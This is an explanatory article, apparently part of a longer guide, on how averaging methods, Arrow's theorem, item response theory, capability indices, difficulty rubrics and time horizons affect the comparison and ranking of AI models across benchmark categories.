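A model's *mean win rate* is the share of the other models it beats in each category, averaged over the categories. It depends only on the order of the models in each category. X beats one of the two other models in A, one in B and both in C, so its mean win rate is 4/6.

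| | Raw mean | Min-max | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 63.3 | 0.85 | 4/6 |
| Model Y | 59.7 | 0.75 | 5/6 |
| Model Z | 51.7 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose model Y leads model X by 2 points in each of categories A and B, and X leads Y by 15 points in category C. With the raw mean, one point in C makes up for one point in A. Min-max rescaling divides each category's scores by their range across all the models compared. If that range is 7 points in A and 20 in C, it takes almost three points in C to make up for one in A. With the win rate, a point counts only if it moves a model past another one, so Y's two small leads outweigh X's large one when the two models are compared. With a few hundred items per category, however, both of Y's leads could easily be due to chance.

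All three methods rank Z last because Z is last in every category. If one model beats another in every category, the choice of average doesn't affect their order.

### The effect of adding other models

Suppose the comparison also includes two weaker models, P with scores of 80, 20 and 55, and Q with 80, 20 and 54. Each model is now compared with four others in each category, for a total of 12 comparisons. X wins 10 of them, but Y wins only 9 because P and Q both beat it in C. X now leads on win rate, although neither X's scores nor Y's have changed.

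Adding a model can also reverse the order of X and Y under min-max rescaling. If the only added model scores 85, 30 and 0, perhaps because its software crashed on every item in C, the range in C grows from 20 points to 60. X's large lead over Y in C shrinks to 0.25 on the new scale, and Y moves ahead with an average of 0.92 to X's 0.85. Of the three methods, only the raw mean keeps X and Y in the same order regardless of which other models are included.

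According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), HELM began with the mean win rate because its scenarios had different metrics whose values can't sensibly be added. In 2025, the newer HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to the raw mean score because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in score.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

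Averaging over items instead of categories weights each category by its number of items. If A has 800 items and B and C have 100 each, X answers 82.0% of all 1,000 items correctly and Y answers 82.3%, so Y leads. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard that combines seven Arabic benchmarks, uses at most 1,000 random items from each subset to reduce such imbalances.

Even when every category has the same weight, categories with more widely spread scores affect the mean more. *HELM Long Context* (2025), also from Stanford CRFM, ranks 11 models by their raw mean over five tasks with long inputs. Scores on HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, range from 0.35 to 0.70. Scores for summarizing novels range only from 0.110 to 0.176, because they measure word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary uses different words. The gap between the worst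 and best summarization scores changes a model's mean by about 0.01, compared with 0.07 for HotPotQA. Llama 4 Scout has the best summarization score but ranks eighth overall.

Applying the other two averages to the leaderboard's task scores (with ties as half a win) gives these results for its top five models:

| | Raw mean | Min-max | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.940 | 0.92 |
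| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.699 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.689 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first on all three measures. GPT-4.1 mini ranks second on the raw mean but fifth on win rate, while Llama 4 Maverick ranks fifth on the raw mean and second on win rate. Each task also has only 100 items, so gaps of a point or less between the means are weak evidence of a real difference. The results support placing GPT-4.1 first but don't settle the order of the next four models.

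Changing the rule for combining scores can affect whether models appear to have overtaken people, as well as the order of similar models. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE, an older collection of language tasks whose leaderboard included a human baseline. The baseline ranked up to 13 places higher under these rules than it did on the mean. Two of the rules put it second, because people had the best score on several tasks.

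### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to look for a better rule that uses only rankings but doesn't let newcomers reverse the order of X and Y. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no such rule exists, given some modest further demands. His theorem is about elections, but Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. With three or more models, no rule that combines task rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

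- No single task dictates the overall order.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two.
- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

The win rate fails the third condition, as the comparison of P and Q showed. The theorem doesn't cover the raw mean, which uses the scores themselves, but the raw mean avoids the problem only by assuming that a point is worth the same in every category. Zhang and Hardt note that when improvements are easier to get on one task than on another, a mean gives developers more credit for the easier improvements.

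### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how often rankings change in practice, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. They scored each benchmark's diversity from 0 (all tasks rank the models identically) to 1 (the rankings are as varied as random ones). They then searched for the largest change they could cause in the overall ranking without changing the order of the models on any task.

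For benchmarks that average scores, they did this by simulating random errors in the answer keys. If half the answers in a task's key are random, the expected gap between any two models on that task halves, but the models keep their order. In the example, randomizing 90% of C's key would cut X's lead there from 15 points to 1.5, and Y would come first on the raw mean.

Across seven such benchmarks, the more diverse ones had less stable rankings (correlation 0.96). On the Open LLM Leaderboard (diversity 0.82), the search could reverse the order of 54% of pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE (diversity 0.16), it could reverse 11%.

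These figures describe the worst case, and the term "random errors" understates the change. Shrinking every gap on a task by half affects the ranking in exactly the same way as halving the task's weight. The search could make one task count 100 times as much as another, which few people would call irrelevant. The finding is better read as showing that weights matter a lot when tasks rank models differently and hardly at all when they rank them similarly. Even when no task could count more than twice as much as another, 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, and one model moved about 45 places.

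For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of the models and looked for the selection of weaker models that would most change the order of the top models. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half of the maximum distance. But seven of these benchmarks covered only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the distance was two places. The link with diversity was also weaker here (0.61).

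### When a consistent ranking is possible

Arrow's fourth condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, even those that may never occur. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) drop this condition and ask when *pairwise majority* works. This rule ranks one model above another if it wins on more criteria than it loses on. Other models can't affect how two models compare, but the rule may produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

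The criteria in this study are metrics for one set of questions, such as accuracy, speed and length of answer, not task categories. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of these three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no ranking of the models can agree with all three results.

Such circles can't arise if no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of models. In the example, A and B rank the models Y, X, Z and C ranks them X, Y, Z, so the criteria disagree only about X and Y. Pairwise majority gives the order Y, X, Z, and adding P and Q doesn't change it.

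A looser condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side of it lower the further away they are. For an odd number of criteria, this also rules out circles. On MMLU's questions about human aging, the line runs from GPT-4-1106 (the most accurate) through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5 (the fastest). GPT-4-0613 is a reasonable compromise because it gives the shortest answers and comes second on the other two metrics, so it beats each rival on two of the three.

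Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of them, at least one of three such conditions held for all 57 MMLU subjects. The choice of metrics partly explains that figure, because four of the six check the same answers in slightly different ways and are almost bound to agree. With one accuracy metric plus speed and length, the line condition held in only 40% of cases, though pairwise majority still gave a consistent ranking in 81%.

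The conditions guarantee a consistent ranking but are not necessary for one, so if none is met, the study recommends checking the majority results directly. If there is no consistent ranking, one model may still beat every other. If no model does, an evaluator can report the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, only four met one of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had one model that beat every other.

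There is less evidence on task categories, but it is encouraging. Gordienko and colleagues used tasks as the criteria in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* and found a model that beats every other on both suites they examined.

However, a consistent ranking isn't necessarily useful. Pairwise majority ranks Y above X because Y leads by 2 points in two categories, and it would do so even if X led by 50 points in C.

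### Training on a few categories

The method of averaging also affects how much a developer can gain by preparing a model for a few categories. In the original table, Z is last in every category. If its developer trained it on B's test items and raised its B score to 100, its raw mean would be 75, well ahead of X's 63.3. Z would still be last by win rate, and its developer would have to do the same in a second category to put it first.

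Gordienko and colleagues made this calculation for every model on two suites: MMLU with 22 models and 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard with 4,507 models and 24 tasks. They assumed that training on a task's data raises the score to 100% and leaves other tasks unchanged. For the median model, the smallest share of tasks needed to reach first place was:

| | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 54% |
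| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

The median model is an odd choice for judging the threat, since a developer is more likely to cheat with a model that is already close to the top. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough to put 14% of models in first place under the mean and 5% under the win rate. With 22 models, that is three models and one, including the current leader in each case, so two challengers could take first place under the mean and none could under the win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks would be enough for 0.98% of models under the mean, 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The mean is still easier to exploit than the win rate, but for models near the top, pairwise majority is the hardest of the three to exploit.

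The study also proves that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for both suites with standard software.

Real training on leaked items would usually raise scores by less than the study assumes and might lower them in other categories. But smaller, legitimate gains also affect the raw mean. Y trails X by 11 points summed across the categories, so a 12-point gain in either B or C from benchmark-aligned training data would put Y first.

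### Missing scores

An average can also change because a model has no score in some category. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* contains an example from published results, in which GPT-4.1-mini averages 68.5% and the larger GPT-4.1 averages 66.4%. GPT-4.1's average is lower only because it includes a 27.0% on SimpleBench, a hard set of trick questions for which GPT-4.1-mini has no score. On the seven benchmarks with scores for both models, GPT-4.1 leads by 72.0% to 68.5%.

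Using only shared benchmarks fixes that problem, but GPT-4.1's lead still depends on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 54.6% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 23.6%. Without that benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini has the higher average, 76.0% to 74.9%, and it scores higher on four of the seven. A fair summary is that GPT-4.1 is much better on this programming test and the two models are close on the rest.

Comparing models only on shared benchmarks also wastes data when there are many models, since few benchmarks may have a score for all of them. The alternative is to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and adjust for it, as the paper does with the Rasch model.

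### Publishing the categories without a winner

Some benchmark designers choose not to combine category scores into one number. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes CALAMITA, for which more than 80 contributors wrote 22 challenges with 95 subtasks. The tasks range from translation and summarization to commonsense reasoning and fairness, so their metrics have little in common.

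CALAMITA uses a taxonomy to group its challenges by the ability they test, which helps readers see patterns across related tasks. Each challenge also keeps task-specific metrics, which show in more detail where a model fails. Nissim and colleagues don't aim to declare an overall winner among the four models they tested.

Reporting a separate score for each group of tasks avoids an arbitrary decision about how much, say, translation quality should count relative to fairness. But someone who needs one model for several purposes must then choose their own weights. Any average within a group also needs weights, so the same problem can recur on a smaller scale.

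### When an average is defensible

An average makes sense when its weights come from a stated use. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks a month, of which 800 resemble the items in A, 150 those in B and 50 those in C. X would complete 720 + 60 + 30 = 810 of them and Y would complete 736 + 63 + 22.5, or about 822, so Y is the better choice. For a company with 400 tasks like A's, 200 like B's and 400 like C's, X is the better choice because it would complete 680 tasks and Y would complete 632.

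These totals count completed tasks rather than measure ability, so the categories don't need to be equally hard. But the items must resemble the company's tasks, and each score must be the share of tasks completed. A mean of accuracy and word overlap isn't a share of completed tasks. If the items are multiple choice and the real tasks aren't, correct guesses will inflate the totals. If a failure in C costs the company ten times as much as one in A, the weights should also reflect that.

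The first company may not need an average. If it can choose a model for each category, it should use Y for A and B and X for C, which completes 829 tasks.

Someone who publishes a table for many kinds of user can't know how each would weight the categories, but can report how much the ranking depends on the weights. On a weighted mean, X leads Y whenever C has more than about 12% of the weight, however A and B share the rest. This is more useful to a reader than the raw means of 63.3 and 59.7, because it is easier to judge whether C makes up an eighth of one's work than whether a point in C is worth a point in A. For default weights, *Vote'n'Rank* suggests giving each group of similar tasks the same total weight, which keeps 20 near-identical tasks from outweighing everything else. Equal group weights are still a choice, though, and they fit a user's needs only if the user's work is divided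 equally among the groups.

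## How to build a scale on which categories can be compared

X's scores of 88% in category A and 50% in category B don't show which of the two it is better at, because nothing in the percentages fixes how hard B is compared with A. A common scale needs an outside reference that stays the same in both categories. Researchers have used four:

| Fixed reference | What "X is better at A than at B" then means |
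|---|---|
| The content of the items | X solves more of the same problems in form A than in form B |
| A group of other models | X does better in A than in B compared with those models |
| Written definitions of difficulty | X copes with a higher defined level in A than in B |
| A group of people | X does better in A than in B compared with those people |

These are four different claims, and one can be true of a model while another is false.

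### The same items in two forms

If two categories contain the same problems in different forms, subject matter can't explain a difference in their scores. The comparison of news questions with and without answer options, described earlier, worked this way. Translated benchmarks do the same on a larger scale, but translation may make an item harder or easier.

Exam designers have a similar problem when different groups of people take the same test. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a word problem about cricket scores might be harder for pupils in countries where few people know the game than for equally able pupils elsewhere.

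Dhar and colleagues looked for DIF between languages instead of groups of people. They used the translated mathematics problems described in the first section and 400 exam questions from MMLU in seven languages. Fitting the Rasch model separately in each language produces scales with different zero points. To line the scales up, an analyst uses *anchor items*, which are assumed to be equally hard in both languages. An invented example:

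| | Difficulty on the English scale | Difficulty on the Swahili scale | Swahili difficulty minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor item 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Anchor item 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Item 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Item 4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Both anchors are 0.5 higher on the Swahili scale, so the analyst subtracts 0.5 from every difficulty and ability on it. Item 3 then matches its English version, but item 4 is 1.5 units harder in Swahili. A model with a 50% chance of solving item 4 in English would have an 18% chance in Swahili. If X's ability is 1.0 on the English scale and 1.2 on the Swahili scale, the Swahili figure becomes 0.7, so X is 0.3 units less able in Swahili.

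Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. Among the other items, an average of 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the exam questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Swahili had some of the highest rates, at 63% and 69% respectively. Across all the items tested, the average shift changed a model's chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. These figures count shifts in both directions, so some shifts would cancel out in a category's average. The study covers only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and awkward translations may affect larger models less.

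Translators can repair or remove items whose difficulty shifts between languages, but removing them may change what the test covers. Difficulty ranks agreed better across languages for science and medicine than for other subjects, so removing the unstable items might leave a test with a larger share of science questions.

A shift that affects every item is harder to detect. If clumsy translation made all the Swahili items 0.5 units harder, including the anchors, the analyst would conclude that the models were 0.5 units less able in Swahili. Choosing anchors with stable ranks can't rule this out, because the shift leaves the ranks unchanged. Testing people who are equally fluent in both languages would help detect the shift.

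The main limitation is that most categories have no matching items. A mathematics problem can be translated into Swahili, but no history question corresponds to it. Matching can therefore show whether a language, format or working condition makes tasks harder for a model, but it can't show whether the model is better at mathematics than at history.

### Linking categories through shared models

When several models have scores in both categories, they can serve as the reference. Under the Rasch formula, a model's ability minus a category's difficulty equals its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of its odds of a correct answer. For the four models in the first section's extended example, these are:

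| | Scores in A and B | Log-odds in A | Log-odds in B | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88%, 50% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Model Y | 73%, 27% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Model V | 70%, 31% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Model W | 55%, 15% | 0.2 | −1.7 | 1.9 |

The average drop is 1.9, so this method treats B as 1.9 units harder than A. V's drop is about 0.2 smaller than average, so V is slightly better at B than at A relative to this group. X and Y are very slightly better at A. If a fifth model with a drop of 0.9 were added, the average would fall to 1.7 and V's drop would be about average.

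The linked scale can also be used to compare models that share no category. If one new model scores 88% in A and another scores 50% in B, they are almost equally able, provided that B is 1.9 units harder than A for both models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It treats each benchmark as a single item and uses the first section's formula with discrimination, calling ability "capability" and discrimination "slope". The slope is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. It then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

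The data don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, the last two at high reasoning effort. This puts o1-mini about halfway between the other two, though each number means little on its own.

### What a single capability leaves out

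Because each model has the same capability value on every benchmark, any specialisation, such as being better at coding than at vision, shows up as an error in the predicted scores.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. One exception was the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper calls this weak evidence that the developers had optimised their models for different work.

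Readers need these errors to compare categories. Epoch AI, which led the work, now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to get a separate score for mathematics or software engineering. The method keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from only the benchmarks in that domain. Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of those benchmarks, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

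A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

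The calculation puts every domain on the same level as the general index, so the results don't show that Claude solves a larger share of software tasks than of mathematics tasks, or that it is closer to human experts in software. If all the models were poor at mathematics, the method would rate the mathematics benchmarks as difficult, and the models' mathematics scores wouldn't be lower. Linking can reveal one model's unusual strengths and weaknesses, but it can't distinguish a weakness the models share from the difficulty of the benchmarks.

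Several other things can distort the link:

- Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of their scores lie on the flat part of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* thinks it probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.
- Dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the scale, although the questions would be the same.
- The link assumes that a benchmark is equally hard for all models of the same capability. *Measurement invariance* is the name for this property. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for tests designed specifically for AI, points out that fine-tuning a model on legal questions doesn't raise its general intelligence. It concludes that invariance can't be taken for granted between models trained on different data.

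Unequal practice can therefore change a model's position in one domain. Epoch also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively.

### One scale or several

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores one number can capture. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

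The largest component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on everything. The next component gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer and playing the factory game Factorio, and negative weights to video questions, visual physics puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

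This second pattern was only borderline significant compared with random data. The analysis also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which could strengthen or weaken such a pattern. But the later results on software engineering and mathematics fit the pattern fairly well.

The first component has two possible explanations. One underlying ability may improve performance on every kind of task, or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters for linking. If developers have to work on each ability separately, the relation between A and B could change as soon as they invest more in one ability. The analysis treats Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities.

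A single scale can also hide a real decline. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used item response theory to track models during training. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 other models, then gave each model the items most informative at its current ability. They first tried one ability scale across six benchmarks.

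One of the models Hofmann and colleagues followed, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful during training, and its performance on TruthfulQA fell. Its estimated ability on the single scale for all benchmarks still rose, because the method gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items on which models improve as they improve generally, and those items hid the decline. Hofmann and colleagues switched to a separate scale for each benchmark, which worked better. Estimating two to five abilities per benchmark, instead of one, did not consistently improve the fit further.

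Separate scales are useful within a benchmark. Ability estimates from 100 randomly chosen items predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.6 places, compared with 16.9 for accuracy. But an ability of 1 on the MMLU scale isn't equivalent to an ability of 1 on the TruthfulQA scale. A model's standing among the same reference models can be compared across benchmarks. If it beats 80 of the 102 reference models on one benchmark and 40 on the other, it is better at the first relative to that group.

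### Defining difficulty in words

Linking depends on which models are in the group and misses weaknesses they all share, because it uses other models as the reference. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to define difficulty without referring to other models. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (the task doesn't need this at all) to 5 and above, with three example items per level.

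GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. The resulting test set, called ADeLe, has 18 ratings for every item. A question about what one person believes another person knows might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers:

1. Keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level.
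2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level of the chosen demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these rates.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For Llama-3.1-405B in natural science, 3,785 items remained after the first step, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. The model should therefore solve about half of the items at that level, a larger share of easier items and a smaller share of harder ones.

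Changing the mix of items needn't change a model's estimated ability. Llama solved 62% of the items in the calculation. If someone added many copies of the level 5 items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 and its estimated ability would stay the same. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change the estimate either. The scale can also reveal a weakness that all models share, because an item's level doesn't rise when models do poorly on it.

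### Who sets the levels

The scale depends on the people who wrote the rubrics and, to a lesser extent, on the model that applied them. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of items. Their agreement averaged 0.83 across the 18 demands, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five then worked toward a consensus, and the agreement between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86. This suggests GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people did.

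It doesn't show that the levels are right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no ground truth in the levels" and don't regard human ratings as a gold standard.

Comparing two categories requires a further assumption. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and 3.5 in logical reasoning. Concluding that it is better at science assumes that level 4 is equally demanding in both rubrics. Agreement among raters doesn't test this, because they could all apply two badly matched rubrics in the same way. If the authors had placed today's level 4 science items at level 3, the model's science score would have dropped without any change in its answers.

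Zhou and colleagues argue that a rubric also gains support if it helps predict performance. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, a predictor that used their ratings forecast a model's successes and failures better than predictors based on the text of the items. But a predictor learns from data how much each scale matters, so it can compensate for two scales that don't match. Its success is therefore good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but little evidence that equal levels mean equal difficulty.

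Most benchmarks also contain no items that require spatial reasoning or an understanding of minds, so there are fewer items for estimating those abilities. The scales are most convincing for comparing two models on one demand or for explaining why a model fails on a particular item. A large gap in levels between demands suggests a real difference, but a gap of half a level could easily come from the wording.

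### Task length as a common unit

Time has the same unit in every category. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to describe how difficult a task is for people. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs, that the model completes half the time. It has nothing to do with how long the model itself works. With t as the human time for a task and h as the model's horizon:

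P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the usual formula with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty, so each doubling of the human time makes a task one unit harder. With a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of one hour, a model completes 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* converted existing results from nine benchmarks into horizons, correcting for guessing where needed. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. The percentages alone couldn't have shown this gap, because the tasks in the different benchmarks took people very different amounts of time.

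### Where human time misleads

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This relation was strong for LiveCodeBench programming problems but weak for video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning, and a person can skip through it. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison and suggests that a plain percentage may be more informative for them.

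When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR can't estimate the slope, so it assumes 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. Suppose a model completes 35% of a set of two-hour tasks. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of one hour, but a slope of 0.3 gives 30 minutes and a slope of 1.2 gives 85 minutes. The error from assuming the wrong slope grows as the score gets further from 50%.

The human times were often estimates as well. For the mathematics contest, METR's researcher estimated them from the length of the exam, assuming a contestant near the top 250 in the United States. For computer use, they came from the length of recorded demonstrations. If the people in one category were slower, the model's horizon there would be longer even if the model did not change.

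These uncertainties could produce a twofold gap, but they can't easily explain a 40- to 100-fold one. The large gap doesn't show why the models did badly. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model could therefore plan such tasks well and still have a very short horizon.

In January 2026, one of the method's main authors wrote a list of cautions for METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Different conventions for measuring human times could change horizons by more than a quarter. Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between domains, and can be as short as about two minutes, as for Claude Sonnet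 4.5 on the physical task of making coffee.

Newer figures come from a larger set of software tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as accessed in October 2026, lists time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 2.7 to 10.4) and 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 60.6). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The new figures cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they don't update the comparison with computer use, and that gap may be quite different now.

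### The same people in every category

Time horizons compare models with professional programmers in one category and skilled mathematics students in another. A stricter design gives all the tests to the same people. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, though not every child in Colombia did every task. The six tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, reasoning about other people's beliefs, visual patterns and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned).

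Children got easier or harder items depending on how they were doing, so their raw percentages weren't comparable. The researchers used item response theory to estimate how every child would have done on every item, then calculated the average accuracy on each task. This measures how hard the tasks are for one broad group of people.

The tasks that were hard for children were broadly the same ones that were hard for vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and the more accurate models resembled the children more closely. The main exceptions were vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they all scored close to chance (50%). Relative to these children, the models were clearly better at vocabulary than at mental rotation. Different chance scores can't explain this, because guessing earns only 25% on the vocabulary task.

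Going further and giving a model a "mental age" for each task would be risky. Within a task, item difficulty for children was only modestly related to item difficulty for models. In mathematics, children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. In mental rotation, flat shapes were easier for children and solid ones were easier for models. A mathematics test with more fractions would therefore raise the models' standing against the children. The items are also public, so some models may have trained on them.

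Adults and models differ even more. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add groups of people to Epoch's scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and score near chance on specialised science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single order of difficulty fits both, so the researchers gave each model and group four ability scores.

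Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different results for what the four abilities were. These results became consistent only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In most runs, the best models of August 2026 were probably above the average person on abstract puzzles, and in the others they were below. Models have since improved a lot on such puzzles, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

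The word "expert" also needs careful interpretation. On a chemistry test in this study, people with a doctorate in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers note that scores on such tests depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do research. The model was better than the chemists at answering this kind of question, but that doesn't show it is better at research.

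### When two scales disagree

Whether a Claude model from 2025 was better at computer use or at mathematics could depend on whether it was compared with other models or with people. Epoch's component analysis found that Claude models were relatively good at operating a computer and relatively poor at the hardest mathematics, compared with other models. But when the best models of the time were compared with people, they had far shorter horizons in computer use than in contest mathematics.

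Both statements can be correct. The comparison with other models matters when choosing a model for computer work, and the comparison with people matters when deciding whether to give that work to a model or a person. A writer who reports either result should state the basis of comparison in the same sentence, as in "relative to other models, it is better at computer use than at mathematics" or "it completes longer tasks in mathematics than in computer use, measured by the time people need".
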